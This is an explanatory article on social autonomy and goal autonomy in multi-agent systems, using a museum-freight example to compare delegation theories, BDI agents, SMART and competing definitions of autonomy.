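# Social autonomy and goal autonomy in artificial agents: negotiating delegated goals and choosing plans

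## What does it mean to delegate a goal to a software agent?

Social autonomy and goal autonomy are two kinds of freedom that a software agent can have when a person or another program delegates a goal to it. Social autonomy is control over whether, and on what terms, the agent accepts the goal. Goal autonomy is control over how it pursues a goal it has accepted. Both ideas belong to the study of multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work with, for or against one another. The party that delegates the goal is called the client, and the agent that receives it is called the contractor.

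Suppose a museum in Rome must get a crate to Turin by Friday. The museum's software agent, A (the client), asks a freight firm's software agent, B (the contractor), to move the crate. B can send it by road, rail or air.

### Agents, goals and plans

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, recall a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question embarrasses agent researchers much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of the field. Their own answer, which they offer as a weak and fairly uncontentious one, is a computer system with four properties:

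- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other agents, and has some control over its actions and its internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

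B has all four properties if it runs without a dispatcher directing it, exchanges messages with A, notices that a train is cancelled and looks for another before anyone complains. It can have all four without being obliged to do what A asks. Wooldridge and Jennings treat that as a separate attribute, benevolence, which is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask of it. If all agents were benevolent in this sense, the question of whether B should take the job would hardly come up.

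*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026), a study of software kits for building agents, still describes current systems by the same four properties. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, instead defines an agent as any system that maintains a goal-directed loop with its environment, whether it is built from rules, reinforcement learning or a language model. A script that books the nine o'clock train every Tuesday, regardless of disruptions on the line, is not an agent under this definition.

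A goal, in the simplest sense, is a state of the world that an agent is set to bring about, such as the crate being in Turin by Friday. A plan is a recipe for achieving it. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) defines plans more precisely. Each plan has a body, which lists the basic actions to perform or the subgoals to reach; an invocation condition, which names the event that triggers the plan; and a precondition, which describes the situation in which the agent can carry it out. B's rail plan might be triggered by a new delivery order and require a train with free space before Friday as its precondition. Its body would list four actions: book the space, drive the crate to the terminal, load it, and collect it in Turin.

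The "BDI" in Rao and Georgeff's title stands for belief, desire and intention, and a BDI agent is a program with an explicit data structure for each. Its beliefs are its information about the likely state of the world, and can be as simple as variables or database entries. Its desires are its objectives. It can have several at once and they may conflict, which is how Rao and Georgeff distinguish desires from goals as AI researchers usually define them. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. The agent updates all three in a repeating cycle. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that a designer can specify a system in these terms without building the three structures into it. They build them in because this helps the system communicate with people and other agents, and they expect it to make the system easier to construct, maintain and verify. Their main example, an air-traffic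 system called OASIS that was then on trial at Sydney airport, ran one such agent for each arriving aircraft.

By contrast, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a language-model agent as a large language model surrounded by two layers of ordinary software. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text, while the scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. Together they run a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool and observes what happened. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), the goal typically arrives as plain text, and the model then writes out subtasks and a plan. The program need not contain a separate list of beliefs or intentions. When Reid and colleagues write that such an agent "plans", they mean that it produces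 output we would associate with planning if it came from a person. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the uses of these systems into assisting people and interacting with other agents. A does both, since it works for the museum's staff and deals with B.

### The task, and what it is to adopt it

People often explain an agent as something that carries out a task on someone's behalf, which already involves delegation. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, gave this as a reason for wanting a theory of delegation. The definitions below come from *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), which sets out the basic framework again.

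A delegates when it needs or wants something that B can do, and builds B's action into its own plan. The museum's plan might be to pack the crate, get it to Turin, unpack it and hang the picture before the opening. B's share is the journey. What A hands over is a task, which Falcone and Castelfranchi define as a pair

τ = (α, g)

where α is an action and g is the state of the world that results from it. They have a reason for keeping the two together. Whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of that action, since there would otherwise be no point in asking for it. And whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which. A may ask only for the crate to be in Turin by Friday, which is g, and have no idea whether α will turn out to be a drive or a flight. Falcone and Castelfranchi write Delegates(A B τ) for "A delegates τ to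 B" and Adopts(B A τ) for "B adopts τ for A".

In the sense used here, B adopts A's goal when B comes to have it because A has it, and keeps it only for as long as A does. Suppose the exhibition falls through and A no longer wants the crate in Turin. If B had adopted the goal, B drops it too. If B wanted a loaded lorry in Turin anyway, say to fulfil another customer's order, its goal only coincided with A's, and B keeps it after the cancellation. Luck and d'Inverno (1995) draw a similar distinction in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* between the agent that generates a goal and the others that later adopt it.

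### Counting on B and contracting with B

Either delegation or adoption can occur without the other, because each can exist in the mind of one party alone. Suppose the Turin gallery has already ordered the move, and A sees the booking in a shared calendar. A writes the delivery into its plan and waits, without hiring another carrier. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. It involves no request, no agreement and no influence on B, which may never learn that A is relying on it.

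Strict delegation rests on an explicit agreement in which A asks and B accepts. A and B then share a set of mutual beliefs, meaning that each holds these beliefs, believes that the other holds them, and so on. The left-hand column below lists the conditions for weak delegation, which all concern A's state of mind, and the right-hand column lists the ten mutual beliefs of strict delegation.

| Weak delegation: what A has | Strict delegation: what A and B mutually believe |
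|---|---|
| The goal of achieving τ | A has this goal |
| A belief that another agent, B, has the power to achieve τ | A has this belief |
| (no counterpart) | B believes that it has the power to achieve τ |
| A preference for achieving τ through B | A has this preference |
| A belief that B will achieve τ in time | A has this belief |
| The goal that τ come about through B | A has this goal |
| The goal of not achieving τ itself, as long as it is relying on B | A has this goal |
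| A belief that B intends to achieve τ in time, if B is the sort of agent that has intentions | B intends to achieve τ for A |
| (no counterpart) | B believes that achieving τ is a goal of A |
| (no counterpart) | B is socially committed to A to achieve τ |

In the weak case, A's trust in B consists of the goal, the preference and the beliefs about B's power and future conduct. The decision to rely on that trust consists of the other two goals, that the task be done through B and that A not do it itself. Falcone and Castelfranchi separate trust from this decision because A can trust B without relying on B. For example, A may be sure that the freight firm would deliver and still send the museum's own van.

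The three rows without a counterpart all concern B, and only the commitment has practical consequences. If B drops the trip in the calendar case, A's plan fails but B has broken no commitment to A, whereas after an agreement B owes A the delivery. Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* accordingly treats goal delegation and goal adoption as the basic ingredients of commitment and contract, and through them of exchange and organisation.

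The ten mutual beliefs do not determine whether B had a say in reaching the agreement, which matters for social autonomy. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow strict delegation to follow from either a request or an order, so all ten beliefs could hold whether B considered the task and accepted it or had no way to refuse.

### Does silent reliance count as delegation?

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, do not count weak delegation as delegation, because they think the delegating agent, A, must say something to the delegate, B. They accept that A relies on B, meaning that A intends B to act so that A's goal comes about and thinks it possible that B will. But they add four conditions. A must intend to tell B that A is relying on B, and that B now has permission to act. A must also have the authority to grant that permission, and B must have been forbidden to perform the action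 before A spoke. In their example, a mechanic may not touch a car's engine until the owner asks for the repair.

This form of delegation is close to a request, because the delegate can refuse. Longin and Nguyen contrast it with a stronger form, close to an order, in which obligation replaces permission. For example, when a company president sends an employee to represent the firm at a press meeting, the employee has a duty to go and cannot decline. The ten mutual beliefs do not distinguish between these two forms.

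Requiring a prior prohibition seems too strict for some cases. The requirement suits the crate, which B may not remove from the museum without permission. But if A asks B to look up a public timetable, it would be odd to deny that A has delegated the search just because B was already free to do it. The disagreement over silent reliance is partly about what "delegation" means. Castelfranchi, in *What is Goal-Delegation*, a short dictionary entry, keeps the broad sense, in which the contractor may not know it is being relied on, and treats acceptance as a feature of the stronger forms. A contractor can accept or refuse a goal only if someone has put it to the contractor, so cases involving social autonomy count as delegation under either definition.

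Castelfranchi also mentions a narrower, institutional sense, in which the client passes on power, resources and responsibility along with part of its plan. Much current work on AI agents starts from this sense. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and hold that, besides splitting a job into parts, someone must assign authority and responsibility, and so settle who answers for the outcome. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) narrows the idea further, to limited authority that an access-control system can check. The client may restrict that authority to certain conditions, such as a region, or give it an expiry date. It may also limit how many times agents can pass the authority on, or require several principals to approve it.

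An agent can receive goals and authority separately. B might accept the job on Monday but lack the code to the museum's loading bay, or still have the code from last month's job but no task that requires it.

### Closed and open delegation

A client also chooses how much of the task to specify. At one extreme, it specifies everything and expects the agent only to carry out one or more elementary actions, as in "Take this lorry on this route at nine." Falcone and Castelfranchi call this pure executive or "close" (closed) delegation. In open delegation, at the other extreme, the client states only a result, or names a complex or abstract action, and leaves the details to the agent. "Get the crate there by Friday" is open, and so is "transport the crate", since the agent still has to decide what transporting will involve. Most real requests fall somewhere between these extremes.

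A delegated goal can also leave open whether and when to act. For example, "Stop if you need to" leaves B to work out what counts as needing to, whereas "If the humidity in the crate passes 60 per cent, stop at the next depot" states the condition in full.

When a request is open, B must search for a plan and apply it, and sometimes choose between several, in addition to doing the physical job. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these planning tasks meta-actions, meaning actions that have other actions as their object. They say that B has discretion over a task when A has left some decision about it to B. A and B may also interpret the same request differently. If A mentions the motorway in passing and B takes it as an instruction, B will treat a delegation that A meant to be open as closed, and may sit in a traffic jam that A would have been happy for it to avoid.

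Tomašev and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "atomic execution", in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, and "open-ended delegation", in which it has the authority to break an objective down and pursue subgoals. They list the size of the objective separately from the freedom the request grants. A large job can leave an agent little freedom, as when a museum dictates every stage of moving an exhibition.

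Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that clients often use open delegation because they don't know enough about the world and how it is changing, not just because they are busy or unskilled. On Monday, A does not know whether roadworks will close a stretch of motorway on Wednesday night, whether Thursday's freight train still has space, or which drivers will be free. B knows some of this and can find out the rest, part of it only once the crate is on its way. A could write a complete specification on Monday, but it would be a guess, and B would have to depart from it or fail. Agents are useful largely because they have local knowledge, expertise or quick reactions that the client lacks, and a client who lacks these cannot dictate every step.

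Falcone and Castelfranchi claim that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions while acting. Even a driver given a fixed lorry, route and hour decides when to brake. This is true, but choosing when to brake is still a much narrower freedom than choosing between a lorry and an aeroplane.

When A delegates part of its plan and leaves the details to B, the two agents can end up carrying out a plan that neither knows in full. The museum's agent knows why the picture must hang by Saturday, but not that the crate spends Wednesday night at a depot. B knows about the depot but not the opening. Such a plan can adapt when one part changes. But B may also make a choice that is bad for reasons it could not have known, such as flying a panel painting that the conservators would never have allowed in an aircraft hold.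 Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this as a drawback of using a capable contractor: the better it is at solving problems for itself, the less passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to deliver something other than what the client had in mind.

How open to make a request therefore depends on which of B's abilities A trusts. To delegate openly, A must trust B to find a plan, choose well among alternatives, stick to its choice and check its own work. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, if A keeps one of these jobs for itself, it trusts some of B's abilities and doubts others. For example, a museum that trusts B to find a route, but not to judge what temperatures an old panel can withstand, will leave the route open and write the temperature limits into the request.

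## What are social autonomy and goal autonomy, and how do they differ?

The claim that B is autonomous is incomplete unless it specifies what B is free to decide and whose control it is free from. Social autonomy and goal autonomy are both freedom from A's control, but they apply to different decisions.

### Autonomous about what, and with respect to whom?

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003), in *From Automaticity to Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a relation between three things:

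*x is autonomous about m with respect to y*

Here x is an agent, m is the goal or decision at issue, and y is the party that might otherwise control it. Suppose m is the crate's route. If A has asked only for delivery by Friday, B is autonomous about the route with respect to A. But if B's firm requires it to send anything over 200 kilos by rail, B is not autonomous about the route with respect to the firm. If m is instead the hour of departure and B has booked a freight train, the rail operator decides. All of this can be true at once, so nobody can judge whether "B is autonomous" is true without knowing which m and which y the speaker means.

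X can be autonomous from Y in one context and not in another, as Castelfranchi (2011) notes in the lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*. For example, B may be free to turn down a job on Monday morning but not that evening, after signing for it. Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, therefore define autonomy relative to a context. X is autonomous from Y over some matter p in context C as long as Y does not impose what X does about p in C.

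Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, find this definition useful but object that "context", "p" and "imposed" are all vague. They propose a stricter version in which an agent is a computation that reads from some data sources and writes to others. The context is the set of sources it reads. Three cases follow:

- B is not autonomous with respect to A if A can write to every source that B reads. A then controls B.
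- B is relatively autonomous if no single agent can write to all of those sources.
- B is absolutely autonomous if even all the agents together cannot.

A controls B if B reads only A's order form, but not if B also reads a railway timetable that A cannot edit. This definition is precise, but it no longer includes the matter p. It does not distinguish a planner that reads the timetable and accepts every job from one that reads it and rejects half of them, although A can impose a job only on the first.

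Nowostawski and Purvis also hold that a process has no autonomy for an observer who can fully predict it. This seems wrong for refusals. If B's firm publishes a rule that it carries nothing over two tonnes, A can predict with certainty that B will refuse a three-tonne statue, but A still cannot make B take it.

Recent work on language-model agents often leaves out part of the relation. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, but doesn't specify whose guidance or on what. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five rising levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, so y is always the user. But B's user is the freight firm, and A is an outsider. If the firm's staff only watch B work, B is at the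 top level whether or not it can refuse A's requests.

### Taking the job and doing the job

In the notation for tasks, where τ = (α, g) pairs an action with its result, the two components are:

- Social autonomy: B is autonomous with respect to A about whether, and on what terms, it adopts τ.
- Goal autonomy: once B has adopted g, it is autonomous with respect to A about which α it uses to bring g about.

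An agent can have either without the other, as the four cases below illustrate.

| | Must take any job A sends | May refuse a job or bargain over it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed procedure | Neither: a script that books the nine o'clock train whenever an order arrives | Social autonomy only: a courier's agent that turns down some jobs and sends all the others through the same depot in the same van |
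| Chooses the means | Goal autonomy only: the museum's own transport planner, which compares road, rail and air but has to move whatever the museum lists | Both: a freight firm's agent that asks for Saturday instead of Friday, agrees a price and then picks a train |

The courier's agent might refuse jobs under a rule its firm wrote, such as "nothing below 80 euros". It then has no freedom over refusals with respect to the firm, but it does with respect to A, because A did not write the rule and cannot suspend it.

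Agents that can plan how to reach a goal but cannot refuse it are common, and some official definitions treat them as having the highest form of autonomy. Omicini's university lecture slides, *On Autonomy*, reproduce a scale from the US military's roadmap for unmanned systems. At the top level, "fully autonomous", a system receives goals from humans and translates them into tasks that it performs without human interaction, though a human can still step in during an emergency or change the goals. The roadmap contrasts this with an automatic system, which can follow a path it is given and correct small deviations but cannot work out a path from a goal. The two kinds of system therefore differ in goal autonomy, and no level of the scale includes the ability to decline a mission.

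Commercial definitions have a similar emphasis. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which models keep "control over how they accomplish tasks". Both describe carrying out a task that someone has already assigned. A system that meets either definition could also be able to refuse a task, but neither definition requires this.

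B can use its social autonomy to gain goal autonomy. For example, it might agree to take the crate only if it can choose the carrier. A might reply that B must send the crate by road, or A will give the job to another firm. If B accepts, it has exercised social autonomy but ended up with little goal autonomy. An agreement can specify the means, so the choice of means can come up both when B decides whether to accept the goal and when it decides how to achieve it.

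A refusal also differs from a failure to find a plan. Suppose the museum's own planner searches every road, train and flight and reports that nothing will reach Turin by Friday. The crate stays in Rome, just as it would if B had refused, but the planner could not have turned down the job. To test whether an agent has social autonomy, one would have to offer it a job that it could easily do but has some reason to decline, such as a badly paid one.

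Whether an action is a means or a goal depends on which agent's plan is being considered. If B chooses rail, it may ask the rail operator's agent, C, to carry the container. The train journey is B's means of serving A, but for C it is a goal delegated by B, which C may be free to refuse. In that case, B cannot use rail unless C agrees, even though A has left the choice entirely to B.

Both freedoms come in degrees. B may be free to negotiate the date but not the price, or to choose which road to take but not to go by rail instead. Researchers have proposed numerical measures for these differences, but the yes-or-no version in the table is enough to distinguish the two components.

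### How the distinctions developed

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, asked which features of an agent's internal design determine its autonomy. He first distinguished two kinds of autonomy, one from the environment and one from other agents, and called the second social autonomy.

An agent is autonomous from its environment when a stimulus alone does not determine its response. In his 2011 slides, Castelfranchi explains that a goal-driven agent uses an event to check whether its goal already holds, and acts only if it does not. When B learns that a train has been cancelled, it looks for another if the crate is still in Rome and does nothing if the crate has reached Turin. B's response depends partly on the crate's arrival, which B represents internally before it happens.

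Castelfranchi's 1995 paper on social autonomy distinguishes executive from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy can choose how to achieve a goal. An agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own, which the 2011 slides call the complete form of autonomy. B has executive autonomy if it can pick the train. It would need motivational autonomy to take A's crate in pursuit of its own goal, such as a larger share of the art-transport business.

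In this early theory, full social autonomy has demanding conditions, which Omicini lists from Castelfranchi. The agent has goals that do not derive from anyone else's will, and it can decide between conflicting goals. It adopts another agent's goal only by choice, and only if it sees doing so as a way to achieve a goal of its own. Other agents can change its goals only by changing its beliefs, and they cannot change those beliefs automatically. Castelfranchi builds this restriction into the design as a pair of filters against influence. The courier's agent in the table falls well short of these conditions because, although it can refuse a job, it has no interests of its own to weigh the job against.

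Four years later, Falcone and Castelfranchi graded autonomy by what the agent may decide:

- Executive autonomy, which goes with closed delegation: the agent decides nothing beyond the execution of the plan. B drives the given lorry on the given route.
- Planning autonomy, which goes with open delegation: the agent chooses its own way to the delegated goal. B picks the train.
- Goal autonomy: the agent may have or find goals of its own. B decides that it wants a depot in Turin.

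"Executive autonomy" has a narrower meaning in the 1999 text than it usually has in accounts of the 2003 chapter, where an agent with executive autonomy chooses how to achieve a goal. A reader who applies the 1999 meaning to the 2003 chapter will mistake an agent that plans for one that only executes.

Falcone and Castelfranchi then set aside the agent's own goals and describe a contractor's autonomy from its client. This autonomy grows as the task becomes less specified and as the client hands over more decisions and gives up more of the checking. Checking means finding out whether an action succeeded. The client can do it itself, leave it to the contractor, ask a third party such as the Turin gallery to confirm the delivery, or drop it. A planner whose client checks every stage has less autonomy than one that reports its own success, even if both can choose the route.

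All of these dimensions concern a task that B already has, so they don't measure B's power to decline it. Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss acceptance in their account of the agreement between client and contractor, and note that negotiation very often comes before it. Anyone who used their grading alone would give the museum's transport planner and the freight firm's agent the same score.

Carabelea and colleagues (2004) instead sorted the forms of autonomy in the literature by what the agent is autonomous from. They used the Vowels approach, which describes a multi-agent system through its agents, environment, interactions, organisation and users (A, E, I, O and U). *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) later defined some of these dimensions. The environment is everything in the system apart from the agents, including databases, energy sources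 and obstacles. Interaction occurs when one agent's influence changes another's internal workings. An organisation is a pattern of cooperation, which may emerge by itself or follow explicit norms.

Each vowel supplies a different y for the relation. User autonomy is relative to users, and B has it if it can book a train without asking its own firm's dispatcher. Social autonomy is relative to the other agents that B interacts with. Norm autonomy is relative to the organisation, and B has it if it can break a rule of the freight association. Environmental autonomy is relative to the environment. In self-autonomy, x and y are the same agent.

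The 2004 classification varies y, whereas the 1999 grading varies m and always takes the client as y. Neither separates the power to refuse from other forms of autonomy. Under the 2004 classification, B's freedom to decline A's job and its freedom to choose the route without A both count as social autonomy, because A is another agent.

Nowostawski and Purvis reject environmental autonomy. In their model, the environment includes everything an agent reads, so an agent autonomous from it would have nothing to compute with. This argument counts against an agent that needs no input, but it doesn't apply to Castelfranchi's version, in which B reads the news of the cancelled train and its goal determines how it responds.

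Carabelea and colleagues also distinguish an external from an internal perspective on autonomy, and use the internal one to compare agent designs. Nowostawski and Purvis explain a similar division. People who take the internal view look for something inside the agent that makes it autonomous, such as the motivations that generate its goals in Luck and d'Inverno's account. A designer who takes the external view assumes that other agents are autonomous, however they work inside, and prepares for them to behave that way. The external view is enough for A, which has to allow for B saying no. A can do this by asking a second carrier for a quote, without knowing whether B has motives or a list of rules.

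### Conflicting uses of the terms

"Goal autonomy" has at least three meanings: choosing a plan for a given goal, having goals of one's own, and choosing among reachable goals. Li (2016), in *Multi-agent System Design for Dummies*, uses the third meaning for an agent that selects reachable goals based on its own mental state and what it perceives. B would have this kind of goal autonomy if it held orders for Turin and Naples and put Turin first because the Naples road was closed. It could do this even if it had generated neither goal and had only one way to carry out each.

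The meaning of "social autonomy" varies as much. It can mean freedom from other agents in general, or that others cannot simply impose goals on the agent, which is close to a power to refuse. Nowostawski and Purvis describe this as a consequence of their own definition. The term can also refer to self-sufficiency. In one published summary of Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2003 chapter, an agent has social autonomy when it can carry out its goals without other agents.

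| Term in the literature | What it means | Freight example | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning autonomy; executive autonomy in its wider sense | Choosing how to reach a given goal | B picks the train | Goal autonomy |
| Goal autonomy, for Falcone and Castelfranchi | Having or finding goals of one's own | B sets out to open a Turin depot | Goal generation |
| Goal autonomy, for Li | Selecting among reachable goals | B does the Turin order before the Naples one | Goal selection |
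| Social autonomy, for Castelfranchi in 1995 and for Carabelea and colleagues | Autonomy from other agents | A cannot dictate B's price, route or timetable | Autonomy from other agents |
| Social autonomy as freedom from imposed goals | Control over whether to take on another agent's goal | B declines the crate, or asks for Saturday | Social autonomy |
| Social autonomy as managing without help | Achieving goals without other agents | B owns every vehicle it needs | Self-sufficiency |

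In Castelfranchi's work, "goal autonomy" most often means having goals of one's own, but it never means that here. The difference causes some confusion for anyone who moves between the two usages, but it lets "social autonomy" and "goal autonomy" both describe decisions about a single delegated goal.

Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, make a similar division under other names. They list the kinds of autonomy an agent can lose by joining a group that appears to outsiders as a single agent. A member loses planning autonomy when it relies on another agent to devise its plans. It loses deontic autonomy, named after the logic of obligation and permission, when it commits to letting another agent oblige, permit or forbid it to pursue a goal. The two losses often occur together, since an agent with authority over another needs to know its schedule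 and may as well write it. But Schillo and Fischer say they need not coincide, because a member can answer to two superiors, each with authority over different resources.

In their framework, an agent accepts another's authority while the system is running, by giving up some of its own autonomy. The designer does not fix who has authority over whom. B's firm might sign a one-year contract to carry whatever the museum sends. B had social autonomy when deciding whether to sign, but it has none about the crate that arrives in March. How long this lasts depends on B's exit autonomy, the power to leave the arrangement. If the contract has a month's notice period, B can be free to refuse again by April, but if it has no exit clause, B must wait out the year.

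Group membership can also take away an agent's freedom to accept a goal. If B joins a group of carriers and promises to do all art transport through the group, it would break that promise by taking A's crate on its own account. Schillo and Fischer class this as a loss of goal autonomy because B can no longer freely choose its goals. In the terms used here, it limits B's social autonomy, and the limit comes from the group, since A would be happy for B to accept.

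### Why self-sufficiency is a separate matter

B owns no trains, so it needs the rail operator to send the crate by rail, and the rail plan fails if the operator is on strike. This dependence affects what B is able to do. But B can still turn A down, so it keeps its social autonomy, which concerns who decides whether B will try.

The opposite combination is also possible. The museum's transport department might have its own lorries, drivers and climate-controlled store, and need no help to reach Turin. If it must carry whatever the director lists, it is self-sufficient for the job but has no social autonomy with respect to the director. Schillo and Fischer make the same distinction. An agent that lacks skills or resources cannot achieve a goal alone, whereas an agent that has accepted another's authority may have everything it needs and still have to wait for permission.

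Falcone and Castelfranchi recognise at least two meanings of "autonomy", self-sufficiency and freedom over actions and goals. They treat self-sufficiency as relative to the client, so the less B depends on A for the resources a task requires, the more autonomous B is from A in that task. B would be less autonomous from A in this sense if it needed the museum's only climate-controlled crate, but its need for a rail operator makes no difference.

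Few agents that work with others are self-sufficient, so a definition of autonomy that required self-sufficiency would exclude most of them. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post on Conte and Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action*, describes agents' autonomy as bounded by their dependence on one another and by the influence they exert. One agent can lead another to adopt a goal that is not in the other's interest. For instance, if A mentions that the museum will soon award a large contract, B might take a badly paid crate in the hope of winning that contract. B still makes the decision, although A has influenced it.

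Dependence can also bring new options. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) argue that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also give it powers and resources, and even increase its autonomy. For example, a freight association may bind B to common rules on packing and insurance but give it access to trains across Italy, and so more routes than it had alone. Whether B has more goal autonomy depends on whether A or the association lets it choose among those routes.

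Freedom to refuse is still worth less to an agent that is not self-sufficient. If the museum provides four-fifths of the freight firm's income, B may have the right to decline every crate but be unable to afford to. Castelfranchi's 1995 paper argues that social dependence and power relations should limit an agent's autonomy, and this is an ordinary way that happens. B can keep its formal social autonomy, since neither its program nor its contract compels it to accept, while A's control over the firm's income makes acceptance the only sensible choice.

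## Must an autonomous agent generate its own goals?

The freight firm's agent, B, can turn down A's crate and pick its own trains even if every goal it has came from the firm. Some researchers would deny that such an agent is autonomous, because they think autonomy requires goal generation, meaning that the agent has goals of its own. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno have developed this view most fully, in a theory called SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types).

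### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1996), in *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling*, describe anything in the world as an entity with four sets: its attributes, the actions it is capable of, its goals and its motivations. They then classify entities by which of these sets have members:

- An object is an entity that can do something: capableof ≠ ∅.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal: goals ≠ ∅.
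- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation: motivations ≠ ∅.

Every autonomous agent is therefore an agent, and every agent is an object. An agent without motivations is a server-agent.

The main example is a factory robot. Without power, the robot is an object, because it can only prop things up or weigh them down. With power but no goal, it is still an object, because it can only move at random. It becomes an agent when it has the goal of riveting a panel to a hull, even if that goal is only implicit in its design. This use of "agent" is very broad, and includes a table while somebody uses it to support a computer, as well as the script that books the nine o'clock train.

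An agent needs motivations to be autonomous. A motivation is a desire or preference that affects how an agent reasons or behaves. Unlike a goal, it does not describe a state of the world to be achieved. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may lead an agent to generate the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, write each motivation as a triple

⟨m, v, b⟩

where m is the kind of motivation, v is a real number for its strength, and b is True if the strength is fixed and False if it varies. Hunger varies, since it grows while an agent goes without food and falls when it eats. B might have a motivation to keep its lorries busy, with a strength of 0.2 on a full Monday and 0.9 on a Thursday when half the fleet is idle. In a simple design, the agent acts on a motivation once its strength passes a threshold, or always acts on the strongest one.

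The agent generates goals by retrieving them from a store of known goals, choosing whichever would do most to satisfy its motivations. It does not add a goal that it already has or one that conflicts with its existing goals, although it may drop some existing goals if doing so would better satisfy its motivations. Luck and d'Inverno give the factory robot motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals to rivet panels, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low and the goal of pausing when it is close to overheating.

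### The regress argument

Luck and d'Inverno argue that some agents must generate their own goals. In their theory, a server-agent has its goal because it is useful to another agent that already had that goal. If the other agent is also a server-agent, it got the goal from a third. The chain cannot go back forever, so some agent must have generated the goal, and it can only have done so from its motivations.

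They call the resulting sequence an engagement chain. A reader looking for a library book uses a terminal, which runs a program, which queries a database. The terminal, the program and the database all serve the goal of finding the book, but only the reader generated that goal. If A, B and the rail operator's agent have no motivations, they form the same kind of chain when they move the crate, with a member of the museum's staff at its head.

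The argument shows that every chain of delegated goals starts somewhere, but not that agents further along the chain lack autonomy, which depends on how autonomy is defined. SMART does not require autonomous agents to originate all their goals. An autonomous agent can adopt another agent's goal if doing so serves its own motivations, and Luck and d'Inverno count this as a form of goal generation. B could therefore only ever carry other people's crates and still be autonomous, as long as the work satisfied one of its motivations.

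SMART also connects motivations with the ability to refuse. A client "engages" a server-agent but "cooperates" with an autonomous one, and Luck and d'Inverno use "cooperates" only for agents that are at least potentially capable of resisting. In their view, a secretary cooperates because he or she can stop helping at any point, but it makes no sense to say that a terminal cooperates with its user. If they are right, an agent with no motivations has no social autonomy.

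The weak point is where the motivations come from. The robot's motivation of achievement is to rivet panels, which is presumably what the factory wanted from it. Had the designer given it the same instruction as a goal, it would have been a server-agent. Huber, in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, objects that an outside force could completely dominate an agent's motivations and SMART would still class the agent as autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno can answer that motivations are non-derivative, meaning that the agent does not derive them from anything more basic. This describes how the agent works, but somebody still chose the motivations, perhaps for the same purpose as a client giving an order.

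### Choosing among goals, whatever their source

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) observe in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* that most people would call a dog autonomous but not a chess computer, although the computer is far better at a hard intellectual task. They think the chess computer has the wrong kind of goals. It can only play chess, so it never has to decide what to do. Unpredictability cannot explain the difference, because the dog and the computer are both deterministic on the standard scientific view.

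On their account, a system is autonomous if it can choose which goal to pursue "from a set of goals, however established". Someone choosing between an evening of television and a trip to the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if both goals existed beforehand. They add that the goals must be top-level and independent of each other. SOAR, a program meant as a basis for general intelligence, automatically creates subgoals as it works on a problem, but this alone does not make it autonomous, because each subgoal only serves the goal above it. According to Huber's summary, some of the goals must also be homeostatic, meaning the system must keep a condition true instead of reaching it once.

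Covrigaru and Lindsay support their view by separating two distinctions that people tend to merge when they talk of "creating one's own goals." The first is between built-in goals, which a system has when it starts running, and acquired goals, which it gets later. The second is between endogenous goals, which the system produces itself, and exogenous goals, which come from outside already formulated as goals. Acquiring new goals is not enough to make a system autonomous, since the operating system UNIX acquires one whenever a user starts a process, and hardly anyone would call it autonomous.

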